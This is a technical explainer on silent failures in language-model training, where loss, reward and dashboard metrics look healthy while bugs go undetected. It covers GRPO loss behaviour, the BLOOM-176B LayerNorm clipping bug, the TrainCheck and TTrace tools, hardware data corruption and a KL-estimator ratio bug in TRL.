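# Silent measurement failures in machine learning: healthy metrics, failing systems

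## What training and monitoring metrics measure, and when a failure is silent

A silent measurement failure occurs when a machine learning system is failing while every metric its operators watch stays in its normal range. These metrics include the model's error on its training text, the reward it earns, its score on a test, and the share of user requests that end in an error message. Operators depend on them because they cannot judge a model's quality by inspecting the model itself. A large language model consists of billions of numerical parameters, called weights. A fault in training leaves the weights somewhat different from what they should have been, but operators cannot see the difference by looking at them.

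Software engineers have found silent failures in the libraries that run neural networks. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), presented as the first empirical study of the subject, examined 1,168 issues reported against the TensorFlow library and documented 77 reproducible silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts them with crash bugs, which stop a program, hang it or raise an exception. After a silent bug, the program keeps running with wrong outputs, wrong gradients or degraded performance. These bugs are all in library code, but a fault can also be in the reward, the test questions or the choice of what to monitor. In those cases, no line of code is wrong and no exception could be raised.

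### Pretraining: loss and gradient norm

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. The number that training pushes down is the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and if the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. So in pretraining the loss measures what training aims at, but only as an average over all the text.

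The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, that the training program uses to work out how to change the weights. The gradient norm is the length of that list taken as a vector (the square root of the sum of the squares). It reduces billions of numbers to one and discards the direction, so a gradient that points the wrong way can still have an ordinary norm. *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay's practitioner's guide to monitoring, describes training loss, gradient norm and loss on held-out text as the default dashboard for later fine-tuning also.

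Engineers look at the loss and the gradient norm together because they reflect different computations. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding bugs in training spread over many processors, explains that the loss reflects the forward computation, from text to prediction, and the gradient norm reflects the backward one, from error to weight changes. The paper also plots a correct run beside a run with a silent bug. The curves of the two runs stayed close for many steps, and the bug became visible in the loss only after 4,000 iterations, and only by comparison with the correct run. A team training a new model for the first time has no correct run to compare against, so a loss that falls slightly less than it should still looks normal.

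Hardware faults leave a similar trace. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected errors into a training computation to imitate processors that return wrong results without reporting a fault. After one injection, the size of the weight update jumped, and the loss rose briefly before settling slightly above its previous level. The gradient norm often jumped too, but the paper uses it only as an auxiliary signal because a jump alone does not show that an update is harmful.

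Training metrics are far more informative when they can be compared with exact expected values. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) describes such a test for the laboratory's modified copy of a public training library. Each time the engineers bring in changes from the public version, they first run a short deterministic training job and require the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use to match a stored baseline bit for bit. These metrics appear on any dashboard, but here each must match an exact value rather than just look plausible as a curve. The test will not catch a bug that was already in the baseline.

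### Reinforcement learning: policy, reward and KL divergence

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning to make the model produce the kind of answers they want. The model samples answers, something scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In this setting the model is called a policy, because it is a probability distribution over what to output next.

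The score is called the reward. It may come from a reward model, which is a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences, or from a checker, which is a program that runs tests or compares the final answer with a stored one. Both give a proxy reward, a computable stand-in for what the developers want. A gold reward is an independent and more trusted measure of the same thing, such as careful human judgement, and usually takes too much work to obtain at every step.

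The calculation uses two frozen copies of the policy, which are easy to confuse. The old policy is the snapshot that produced the current batch of answers, and the program replaces it with every new batch. The reference policy stays fixed, and training discourages the current policy from drifting away from it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the reference policy is a copy of the model made before reinforcement learning began.

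To measure how far the policy has strayed, developers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If $p$ gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each and $q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. A small KL divergence means that the policy still behaves much like the reference policy. It doesn't measure whether that behavior is good, because a model can pick up a harmful habit while staying close to the reference policy, or learn a useful skill while moving far from it.

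The old policy raises a statistical difficulty. Training needs averages over answers that the current policy would give, but the answers at hand came from the old one. Importance sampling repairs this in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] = \sum_x p(x)f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}f(x)\right]$$

The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is the importance-sampling ratio. A token with probability 0.2 under the distribution that produced it and 0.3 under the current one gets a weight of 1.5. The identity holds only if $q$ assigns nonzero probability to everything $p$ can produce and the program computes the ratio from the right two distributions. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the same reason for using the ratio in language model training, which is to approximate the update that samples from the current policy would have produced.

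### The GRPO objective, and a loss of zero

Several of the best-documented silent failures concern Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question $q$ the old policy samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The program turns the rewards into advantages, which state how much better or worse an answer did than its siblings:

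$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Token $t$ of answer $i$ then contributes the term

$$s_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance-sampling ratio for that token, that is, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Training maximises the average of these terms, taken first within each answer and then over the group:

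$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_i = \frac{s_{i,1} + \dots + s_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The clip keeps a single batch from moving the policy too far. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer adds nothing more to the objective once the current policy has made it 1.2 times as likely as before. The subtracted term, $\beta\, D_{i,t}$, penalizes divergence from the reference policy, with weight $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* estimates this divergence token by token as $D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The formula therefore contains two ratios with different denominators and purposes, and a program that uses one in place of the other will still run.

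The loss on the dashboard is $-J$. Take one question and four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. At the first update on a fresh batch the current policy still equals the old policy, hence every ratio is 1 and the clip does nothing. With equal weight for each answer and no KL term, the objective is the average of the four advantages, which is zero. (Some programs divide by the sample standard deviation and get about ±0.87 in place of ±1; the sum is zero all the same.)

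Now suppose that the checker is broken and gives its points to the two wrong answers. The rewards become 0, 0, 1, 1, the advantages −1, −1, +1, +1, and the loss is again zero. The gradient does not vanish in either case. At a ratio of 1 it equals

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

and reversing every advantage reverses this vector exactly. The broken run takes its step in the opposite direction, toward the wrong answers, while the loss, the gradient norm, the mean reward and the spread of rewards all have the same values as in the sound run. As training goes on, mean reward can rise in both.

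In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user who had trained a model in May 2025 posted a loss of 0.0 at every logged step and asked whether the model had trained at all. The weights were changing, since the gradient norm stayed between about 0.07 and 0.12. A reply explained, as above, that with one update per batch the normalised advantages cancel and only $\beta$ times the KL divergence remains. The logged divergence was around 0.00054, so a $\beta$ of 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, would give a loss of about 0.00002, which matches the run's final summary. These figures do not show whether the model improved.

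Under some variants, the loss can move away from zero without any change in the quality of the answers. *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the method in Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, gives a formula that weights every token equally, rather than every answer. If the two good answers in the example have 100 tokens each and the two bad ones have 300 each, the weighted average of the advantages is −0.5 and the loss is +0.5. Swapping only the lengths changes the loss to −0.5.

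OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, explains that the loss such programs minimise has the right gradient at the moment of the update but does not otherwise estimate performance. It says "The loss function means nothing" and recommends looking at average return, the total reward per attempt. Von Csefalvay distrusts mean reward as well. If all four answers in a group earn 1, the mean is perfect, but every advantage is zero and the policy can learn nothing from the group, so he recommends watching the spread of rewards within groups. That is a sound way to check whether learning is still going on, but it does not detect the broken checker, whose rewards have exactly the spread they should have. Mean reward is a good measure of the proxy, but no statistic of the proxy can show whether the proxy is trustworthy.

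Lambert views the loss more favorably. In the course lecture *Lecture 4*, he includes a table of readings for a reinforcement learning run and lists a decreasing policy loss as healthy, but cautions that thresholds vary by model, task and algorithm.

| Signal | What the number measures | Healthy, per Lambert | Unhealthy, per Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average proxy reward of the sampled answers | Steady upward trend | Spikes, oscillation, plateau |
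| KL divergence | Distance from the reference policy | Gradual rise from 0 to 2–5 | Above 10, or flat at 0 |
| Policy loss | The clipped objective with its sign reversed | Decreasing | Diverging or not a number |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens whose ratio left the permitted band | 5–30% | 0%, or above 50% |
| Answer length | Tokens per sampled answer | Stable or slightly rising | Rising without pause |
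| Entropy | Spread of the policy's next-token probabilities | Slow decrease | Collapse to 0 |

Interpreting several of these rows requires knowing settings that the dashboard does not show. Hugging Face's trainer makes one update per batch by default, so the clip never acts and a clip fraction of 0% is correct. It also sets $\beta$ to zero by default, in which case it does not log the KL divergence. Lambert's list of silent bugs includes a program that uses stale token probabilities as if they were current, which keeps the computed ratio near 1, so clipping never activates. On the dashboard, this bug looks the same as a correct run with one update per batch.

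### Benchmarks and deployment

Developers test a model during or after training on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. A benchmark score measures the share of those questions that the model answers acceptably with a particular prompt, sampling method and marking program. Treating the score as a measure of ability assumes that the model has not seen the questions before, that the marking is right, and that the questions resemble the work the model will do. Developers cannot check any of these assumptions from the score alone.

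A test score also has limited resolution. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a real decline of one point can't be reliably distinguished from sampling noise. The choice of score also determines which changes are visible. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy by majority vote over several sampled answers rose, but the chance that at least one sample was correct, known as pass@k, did not. The paper concluded that training had apparently made correct answers more frequent without adding to what the model could solve, a distinction that majority-vote accuracy alone would not have shown.

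Once a model is deployed, its operators use monitors from ordinary software: the error rate (the share of requests that fail), latency (the time to a response) and availability (whether the service responds at all). None of these measures the quality of the response, so a wrong answer delivered promptly counts as a success on all three. User ratings come closer to measuring quality, but only some users rate answers, and their ratings record whether they liked the answer.

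### A formal definition of evaluation blindness

The August preprint *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a single definition for failures of this kind at every stage. Informally, a system exhibits evaluation blindness when it is failing and no measurement currently in use detects the failure. Bajaj is the sole author and lists herself as an independent researcher, so the framework is best taken as a useful vocabulary that has had little outside scrutiny so far.

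In symbols, let $s$ be the state of the system and $\mathcal{M} = \{M_1,\dots,M_n\}$ the measurements in use. For each measurement $M_i$ there is a reference distribution $\mathcal{D}^{M_i}_{\mathrm{ok}}$, the values it takes when nothing is wrong. The detectability predicate is

$$\delta(s,\mathcal{M}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } M_i(s)\notin\mathcal{D}^{M_i}_{\mathrm{ok}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

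A failing state with $\delta(s,\mathcal{M}) = 0$ is evaluation-blind. As long as the set of measurements stays the same, the expected time to detection is infinite. People discover the failure only when someone adds a measurement, downstream harm produces a signal from outside the set, or a person reviews the outputs directly.

Bajaj then distinguishes two kinds of blindness using a larger set $\mathcal{M}^*$, which contains every measurement computable from the system's observable signals. The blindness is structural if $\delta(s,\mathcal{M}^*) = 0$. In that case, no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and the operators need a new kind of evidence, such as human judgements. The blindness is incidental if $\delta(s,\mathcal{M}) = 0$ but $\delta(s,\mathcal{M}^*) = 1$, which means the failure was detectable but nobody had installed the check.

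The broken checker fits the definition of a silent failure. Loss, gradient norm, mean reward and reward spread all lie inside their reference distributions, so $\delta = 0$. A second checker that marks the same answers by another method would raise $\delta$ to 1. The blindness is incidental because the answers are already in the training logs.

Two parts of the definition are less precise than the notation suggests. The first is the reference distribution, which requires a record of healthy runs. No such record exists before the first run of a new model at a new scale, so engineers rely on what a curve usually looks like. The second is the boundary of $\mathcal{M}^*$. Bajaj classes a bug in a training library as structural because, she argues, only comparison with an outside specification could expose it, yet her summary table also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect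 it. The program already computes those ratios, so by her own definition the blindness would be incidental. It seems safer to treat "structural" as a claim about a stated list of signals, which can be revised when somebody thinks of another check.

### Wrong objective, wrong computation, wrong test

The term "evaluation blindness" describes a symptom, so it covers faults with largely different causes and remedies. Discussions of failing metrics often treat three of these faults as one.

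A program with a wrong objective correctly implements a specification that doesn't match what the developers wanted. Examples include the broken checker and a reward model that prefers flattering answers. The fault can also lie in a published formula. The original GRPO objective divides each answer's contribution by its length, so an advantage of −1 comes to −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 per token in one of 1,000. Liu, Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this bias may lead to progressively longer incorrect answers. Two independent implementations of the formula will agree with each other and share the bias, so exposing a wrong objective requires an independent measure of the intended result.

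The reverse case is a wrong computation, where the specification is right but the program calculates something else. Lambert's list of silent bugs includes a loss that counts the tokens of the user's prompt, which the model did not write, and a reward attached to the wrong position in the answer. Better human judgements of the final model might reveal a problem but would not locate the error. Finding it requires comparing the program with a second implementation, or with a relation that must hold in any correct run. Not every comparison will catch a given error. A numerical gradient check, for instance, nudges a weight, recalculates the loss and compares the change in loss with the gradient the program computed. This confirms only that the gradient belongs to the loss in the code, so the check passes even if that loss is the wrong one.

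When a test is faulty, its score can't reliably show whether training went well. For example, the questions may have leaked into the training data, or the answer key may contain mistakes. Improving the reward or correcting the gradient doesn't fix the test, and developers who act on the score may discard a good model or keep a bad one.

A project can have more than one of these failures at once, and one may hide another. If a benchmark uses the same faulty checker as the training reward, its score rises along with the reward and doesn't reveal that the objective is wrong.

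## Model copies that drifted apart during the training of BLOOM-176B

The BigScience research project trained BLOOM-176B, a multilingual language model with 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Early in the run, a bug in the training software caused copies of the same weights to drift apart, while the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers could have caught this computation error by testing an invariant, a relation that must hold at every step of a correct run. In this case, the invariant was that copies of the same weight stay equal.

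### How tensor parallelism splits a model

According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run used 384 NVIDIA A100 processors for three and a half months, or about a million hours of processor time. The model was far too large to fit in one processor's memory. Each complete replica took 48 processors, according to BigScience, so eight replicas trained side by side on different text.

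Within a replica, a technique called tensor parallelism divides single layers among several processors. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a function called GeLU to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. Two processors can share the work if $A$ is cut by columns into $A_1$ and $A_2$, and $B$ by rows into $B_1$ and $B_2$:

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(XA)\,B = \mathrm{GeLU}(XA_1)\,B_1 + \mathrm{GeLU}(XA_2)\,B_2$$

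Each of the two processors computes one term on the right. The processors then add their results in an exchange called an all-reduce, which leaves the full sum on both.

Some parts of the model are too small to be worth splitting. One is LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector $x$ to mean zero and unit variance and then applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

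Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$. BLOOM's vectors have 14,336 entries, so one LayerNorm has 28,672 weights, while a whole layer has about 2.5 billion. Because a LayerNorm has so few weights, every processor in the group keeps its own copy of $g$ and $b$. The copies start equal and should receive the same update at each step. If they do, they stay equal without further communication, so the software did not compare them.

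### The fault in gradient clipping

BF16Optimizer, a new component of the DeepSpeed training library, handled BLOOM's updates. According to Hugging Face, its developers wrote it at the last moment, and the team had to debug it under time pressure. It also clipped gradients to protect the run from oversized steps. If the gradient norm exceeded a limit $c$, the optimizer multiplied the whole gradient by $c$ divided by the norm.

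Clipping should count each copied weight once when it computes the norm, since counting every copy would inflate the result, but it must scale the gradient of every copy. In slides for a talk on the fault, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues show that the code for dropping duplicates was in the wrong branch, so the program dropped them from the list of gradients to scale. The first processor in each group clipped its LayerNorm gradients while the others applied theirs in full, so the copies received different updates from the first clipped step onward.

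*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a fault normally surfaces only when someone merges the processors' pieces of the model into a single checkpoint file. The file holds one set of LayerNorm weights, but the processors' copies conflict. Developers merge the pieces when training ends, or earlier if they have to change how the model is divided. BLOOM's team had 32 spare processors and could replace failed ones without changing the division, which probably removed one reason to merge early. The team found the fault by luck while investigating another error.

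According to the slides, the team took 10 days to notice the problem and 4 more to diagnose and fix it. The paper also gives 10 days for noticing it, but gives 12 days for diagnosis and resolution and mentions 9 additional days for merging the weights and limiting the damage. The figures may differ because of what was counted as a fix, since the team planned a temporary workaround first. In *Sync layer norm*, a draft patch of March 24, 2022, thomasw21 (2022) proposed averaging the copies each time the model used them, until the team could repair the stored weights.

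The first version of that patch also had a silent bug. The operation that added up the copies overwrote each stored copy with the sum. If two copies of a weight both equaled 1, the first pass would correctly use 2/2 = 1 but leave 2 in storage, so the next pass would use 4/2 = 2. A test that resumed training from a checkpoint crashed because the code required the gradient norm to be above zero, and thomasw21 then changed the patch to sum duplicates of the weights instead.

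### Why the loss stayed normal

A model with two stored weights and one shared weight is enough to show the effect. Processors A and B hold the matrix weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and each has a copy of the shared gain, $g_A$ and $g_B$. For an input of 1, the output is

$$y = w_A\, g_A + w_B\, g_B$$

Both copies of the gain start at 1. At some step, the gradient for the gain is −2, the clipping factor is 0.5, and the learning rate (the multiplier that turns a gradient into a weight change) is 0.1. Processor A applies the clipped gradient and moves its copy to 1.1, while processor B skips the clipping and moves its copy to 1.2. Suppose training then adjusts the matrix weights to $w_A = 4$ and $w_B = 3$, and the correct output is 8.

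| Gain in use | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 on A and 1.2 on B, as trained | 8.00 | 0 |
| A's copy on both | 7.70 | 0.09 |
| B's copy on both | 8.40 | 0.16 |
| Average of the copies on both | 8.05 | 0.0025 |

The diverged model fits its target perfectly because the matrix weights have adapted to the gain beside them. Its loss is correct for the model that is running. Evaluating it on held-out text with the same arrangement of processors would not reveal the error, since that would also use both copies. The error appears when one copy replaces the other. In this example, averaging the copies comes much closer to the trained model but still does not restore it.

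Jiang and colleagues measured the damage from merging by reproducing the bug in a small language model, with four processors sharing each layer. Merging raised the loss on test text by 2.74% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.67% after 4,000. On a separate validation set, the increases were 1.14% and 3.05%. The damage was growing with training time, but two measurements on a small model are not enough to determine what BLOOM would have lost after a full run. By Bajaj's definition the blindness was incidental, because all the copies were in memory and comparing them would have exposed the fault at once.

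### TrainCheck: learning invariants from sample runs

The BLOOM bug is easy to check for now that it is known, but it is harder to write checks for bugs that nobody has seen yet, in libraries that change constantly. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that automatically derives invariants from training programs believed to be correct, such as a library's official examples.

TrainCheck first records what a sample program does. It wraps the library's functions to log each call's arguments and results, and it also logs changes to the model and the optimizer. Storing every weight would be too slow, so it stores a hash for each block of weights, which is a short number computed from all the values in the block. Equal blocks have equal hashes. Each log entry also includes context, such as the training step and the processor.

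The tool then tries to fit the log to five general templates. In one, two values should be equal; in others, one operation should occur inside another, or several calls should come in a certain order. The slides illustrate the equality template with three log entries. Two are for the LayerNorm weights on processors 0 and 1, which both have the hash 411977, and the third is for part of a split layer, which has the hash 650462. The hypothesis "blocks of weights are equal" therefore holds for one pair and fails for the other two.

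TrainCheck next looks for a condition that separates the successes from the failures. Here, equality holds between blocks that have the same name and step, are on different processors, and are labeled as belonging to a layer that is not split. TrainCheck adds that condition to the invariant. If it finds no such condition, it discards the hypothesis as a coincidence. Jiang and colleagues chose this approach over counting successes because the equality hypothesis in the BLOOM example failed 38 times for each time it held, so a statistical filter would have discarded the rule they needed.

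During the real training run, TrainCheck logs only the data required to check the chosen invariants and reports any violation. For the BLOOM fault, a sample run on two processors was enough to produce the invariant, even though it used a different optimizer. In the reproduction, clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck reported unequal weights at the third. It found the mismatch among processors that shared layers but not among full replicas, which suggested a problem in the handling of LayerNorm.

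Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that looked for spikes, stalled trends or anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught two in total, both in models that had stopped learning. Six of the 20 errors came from the study they had used to design TrainCheck, so those six are a weaker test than the other 14. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs in public libraries, and developers have since fixed three of them.

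The two errors that TrainCheck missed involved variables it does not record. In one, a library miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped training early, but TrainCheck does not track ordinary number variables. The other corrupted weights inside the function that saves a checkpoint, and TrainCheck does not examine that function's local variables. It also cannot follow code outside Python or code that PyTorch's compiler has optimized. Its hashes show whether two values differ, but not by how much.

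On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2% when it had five or six sample programs to learn from, and below 5% with two or three. But when the researchers applied invariants from one sample program to a user's very different model, 48 of the 100 reported violations were irrelevant. They dismissed these quickly, because 26 of them concerned a function that the user's model was never meant to call.

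The added running time depends on how many invariants the tool checks. Six sample programs yielded about 3,000, which the researchers cut to 100. With 100 invariants, the paper reports a slowdown typically under 2%, though toy models whose steps take almost no time can take up to 1.6 times as long to run. The slides give a slowdown of up to 11% in realistic settings. Over a run of three and a half months, 2% would add about two days and 11% would add nearly twelve, which is longer than the BLOOM fault went unnoticed. The tests used at most eight processors, so they do not establish the overhead at BLOOM's scale.

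### TTrace: comparison with a reference run

Copies of a weight must match exactly, so TrainCheck can compare their hashes. Many other quantities can't be checked this way because two correct programs can compute slightly different values. When several processors share a sum, they add the numbers in a different order than a single processor would, and rounding after each addition can change the result. BF16, the 16-bit number format that BLOOM used, has a rounding error of up to about 0.4% per operation.

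*TTrace* addresses this by comparing a distributed training program with a trusted version that runs on one processor, usually with a smaller model. It gives both programs the same weights and data, runs one training step, and collects the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the network. After reassembling the pieces from the different processors, it computes the relative error between each block of values $A$ in the reference run and its counterpart $B$:

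$$\mathrm{err}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert A-B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

The double bars denote length, as in the gradient norm. To judge whether an error is too large, TTrace needs an estimate of the error that rounding alone would produce. The paper argues that a newly initialized transformer layer (the type of layer in most language models) barely amplifies small changes in its input. Rounding errors should then grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, $L$, so the expected relative error in the output is of the order of $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rounding error of the number format. TTrace estimates the actual size by running the reference program again with its inputs changed by about $\varepsilon$. It uses the difference between the two runs to set the threshold for each block.

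In the experiments, bugs produced errors of around $100\varepsilon$, while the errors of a correct distributed program stayed near $\varepsilon$. This gap makes the method practical, assuming that training is numerically stable.

The bug that took 4,000 steps to appear in the loss curve was in a model's first layer, where the program selected the wrong vectors for some input tokens under tensor parallelism. The loss differed by 3% only after 6 hours and 40 minutes of training on the reference processor, but TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It located the bug by overwriting the inputs of every part of the network with matching values in both programs, so that an error in one part could not spread to the next.

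TTrace detected 11 known bugs in NVIDIA's training software and 3 new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. In one of the new bugs, which closely resembled BLOOM's, the software failed to synchronize LayerNorm weights when it split a text sequence across processors.

Unlike TrainCheck, TTrace examines numerical values in detail, but only for a single step before training. It would have exposed the BLOOM fault only if the gradient in that step had been large enough to trigger clipping. It also depends on a correct reference program, just as TrainCheck depends on its sample programs. A long run can use both tools, with TTrace testing the program beforehand and TrainCheck monitoring conditions that arise later.

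### Hardware that returns wrong results

Correct software can still produce wrong weights if a processor miscalculates. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the hardware reports no fault. Hardware and drivers accounted for 12% of the 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied.

*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how the AI company Adept traced such a fault. A training run produced a NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. When the engineers restarted from a saved checkpoint, the NaN appeared at a different step. This was suspicious but inconclusive, because training normally varies a little between runs. They then made the program fully deterministic, so that every run should give exactly the same numbers, but the NaN still appeared at different steps. In one run there was no NaN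 at that stage, and the loss differed only slightly from all the previous runs, which nobody would have noticed without the deterministic runs for comparison.

The memory's error-correcting circuits had recorded nothing unusual, so the mistake was in hardware they did not protect. The engineers looked for the faulty machine by running the same deterministic job separately on every machine and waiting for one to give a different answer. One did within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, training ran for weeks without a NaN. Elsen and colleagues note that a simpler test of matrix multiplication sometimes missed bad machines, because real training uses more of the hardware.

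During training, Adept also had each machine compute a checksum of its weights and optimizer state every few steps and compared the results across machines. BLOOM's software lacked this check, but Adept's account shows that it can miss some errors. In ordinary data-parallel training, each machine computes a gradient on its own text, the machines add their gradients together, and each then updates its own copy of the weights. If a machine miscalculates the update, its copy differs from the others and the checksums reveal the error. But if a machine miscalculates its gradient, the wrong number enters the sum and every machine makes the same wrong update. The checksums still match, so only repeating the calculation would reveal the error.

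Once, a third of the machines had the same unexpected checksum, which independent faults could not plausibly have produced. The engineers concluded that the sum had been correct at first, but that one machine had corrupted it while passing it along a ring, so every machine further along received the bad value. The check also can't be used when developers save memory by storing each weight on only one machine, because there is no second copy to compare.

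*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied training on machines known to return wrong results. The pretraining loss stayed similar to that of healthy machines, so the loss alone would not have identified the bad ones. But the weights drifted away from the correct ones and settled at different solutions. Different weights can make an equally good model, so the drift does not by itself show that the model got worse.

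Deliberately injected faults can be more severe. In models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found NaNs and lasting changes to the weights, as well as the brief rises in loss described earlier. It proposes watching for suspicious weight updates and recomputing the latest training step when one appears. This effectively limited the damage in the experiments and doesn't require every calculation to be done twice.

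A detector of that kind works best if harmful faults look unusual when they occur. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that the size of the initial disturbance does not reliably predict lasting damage. Some large errors faded as training continued, while other errors biased later updates and did permanent damage. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms may therefore miss a small error whose effects accumulate.

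## A wrong importance-sampling ratio in a widely used training library

Comparing copies of a weight or repeating a calculation on another machine can expose a faulty processor but not a faulty formula, because every machine computes the same wrong number from it. Bajaj describes such a fault in Hugging Face's TRL library. Under one setting, the library's GRPO trainer weighted its KL penalty with a single importance-sampling ratio for each answer, although the formula calls for a separate ratio for each token. A contributor noticed the discrepancy while comparing the code with DeepSeek's published formula. Pull request 6594, a proposed change to the shared code, addressed it.

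The formula was fairly new to TRL. Hugging Face's *Releases* page for the library lists pull request 4638, "implement DeepSeek unbiased KL estimator for GRPO", under version 0.26.0, from December 2025.

### Why the KL estimate needs a ratio

Computing the KL divergence exactly requires summing over the whole vocabulary at every position of every answer. GRPO instead estimates it from the sampled tokens with the term $D = u - \log u - 1$, known as K3, where $u$ is again a token's reference probability divided by its current one. K3 is never negative, and its average over tokens drawn from the current policy equals the KL divergence, because $u$ averages to 1, which leaves only the average of $-\log u$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that practitioners often prefer K3 to the simpler estimator $-\log u$ because it varies less from sample to sample.

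The tokens, however, come from the old policy. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The old policy and the reference policy both give each a probability of 0.5, while the current policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The true divergence of the current policy from the reference is 0.193. K3 gives 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B, and since the old policy samples them equally often, the average is 0.339. This is too high because the old policy samples B more often than the current policy would. The importance-sampling ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Weighting the two estimates by these ratios brings the average to the true value, 0.193.

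*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's model of that name, makes this correction. With $\rho_t$ as the importance-sampling ratio of the current to the old policy for token $t$, the corrected estimate is

$$D^{\text{corr}}_t = \rho_t\,(u_t - \log u_t - 1)$$

The ratio also repairs the gradient, even when the current and old policies are identical. Let $g$ be the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the token more likely. The gradient of the true KL divergence is the average of $-\log u \cdot g$ over tokens from the current policy. Differentiating K3 alone gives $(1-u)\,g$, which has a different average. If a token is 100 times less likely under the current policy than under the reference, the correct factor is −4.6 and K3's factor is −99. The penalty then pushes far too hard to make that token likely again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes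 noisy updates and unstable training to these large factors. Since the ratio itself depends on the current policy, differentiating the product adds a term that removes the error:

$$\nabla(\rho D) = \rho D\,g + \rho\,(1-u)\,g = -\rho\,\log u\; g$$

Other researchers had found the same weakness. Kezhao Liu argues that common KL penalties are biased when the samples come from an older policy, because they leave out importance sampling. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes still logging K3's value but taking the gradient from another estimator, which supplies the factor $-\log u$ directly. That gradient is exact only if the samples come from the current policy.

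### One ratio per token or one per answer

DeepSeek uses a ratio for each token because each $D_t$ compares the two policies on a single choice, the next token given the text so far. Reweighting that choice requires only the ratio for that token.

This leaves a smaller error uncorrected, because the text before each token also came from the old policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the answer, but that product is unstable. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and if each has a ratio of 0.99, it is about 0.00004. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, weighting each token by its own ratio gives an unbiased gradient for the token-level divergence, but an unbiased estimate for whole sequences has high variance when the sequences are long.

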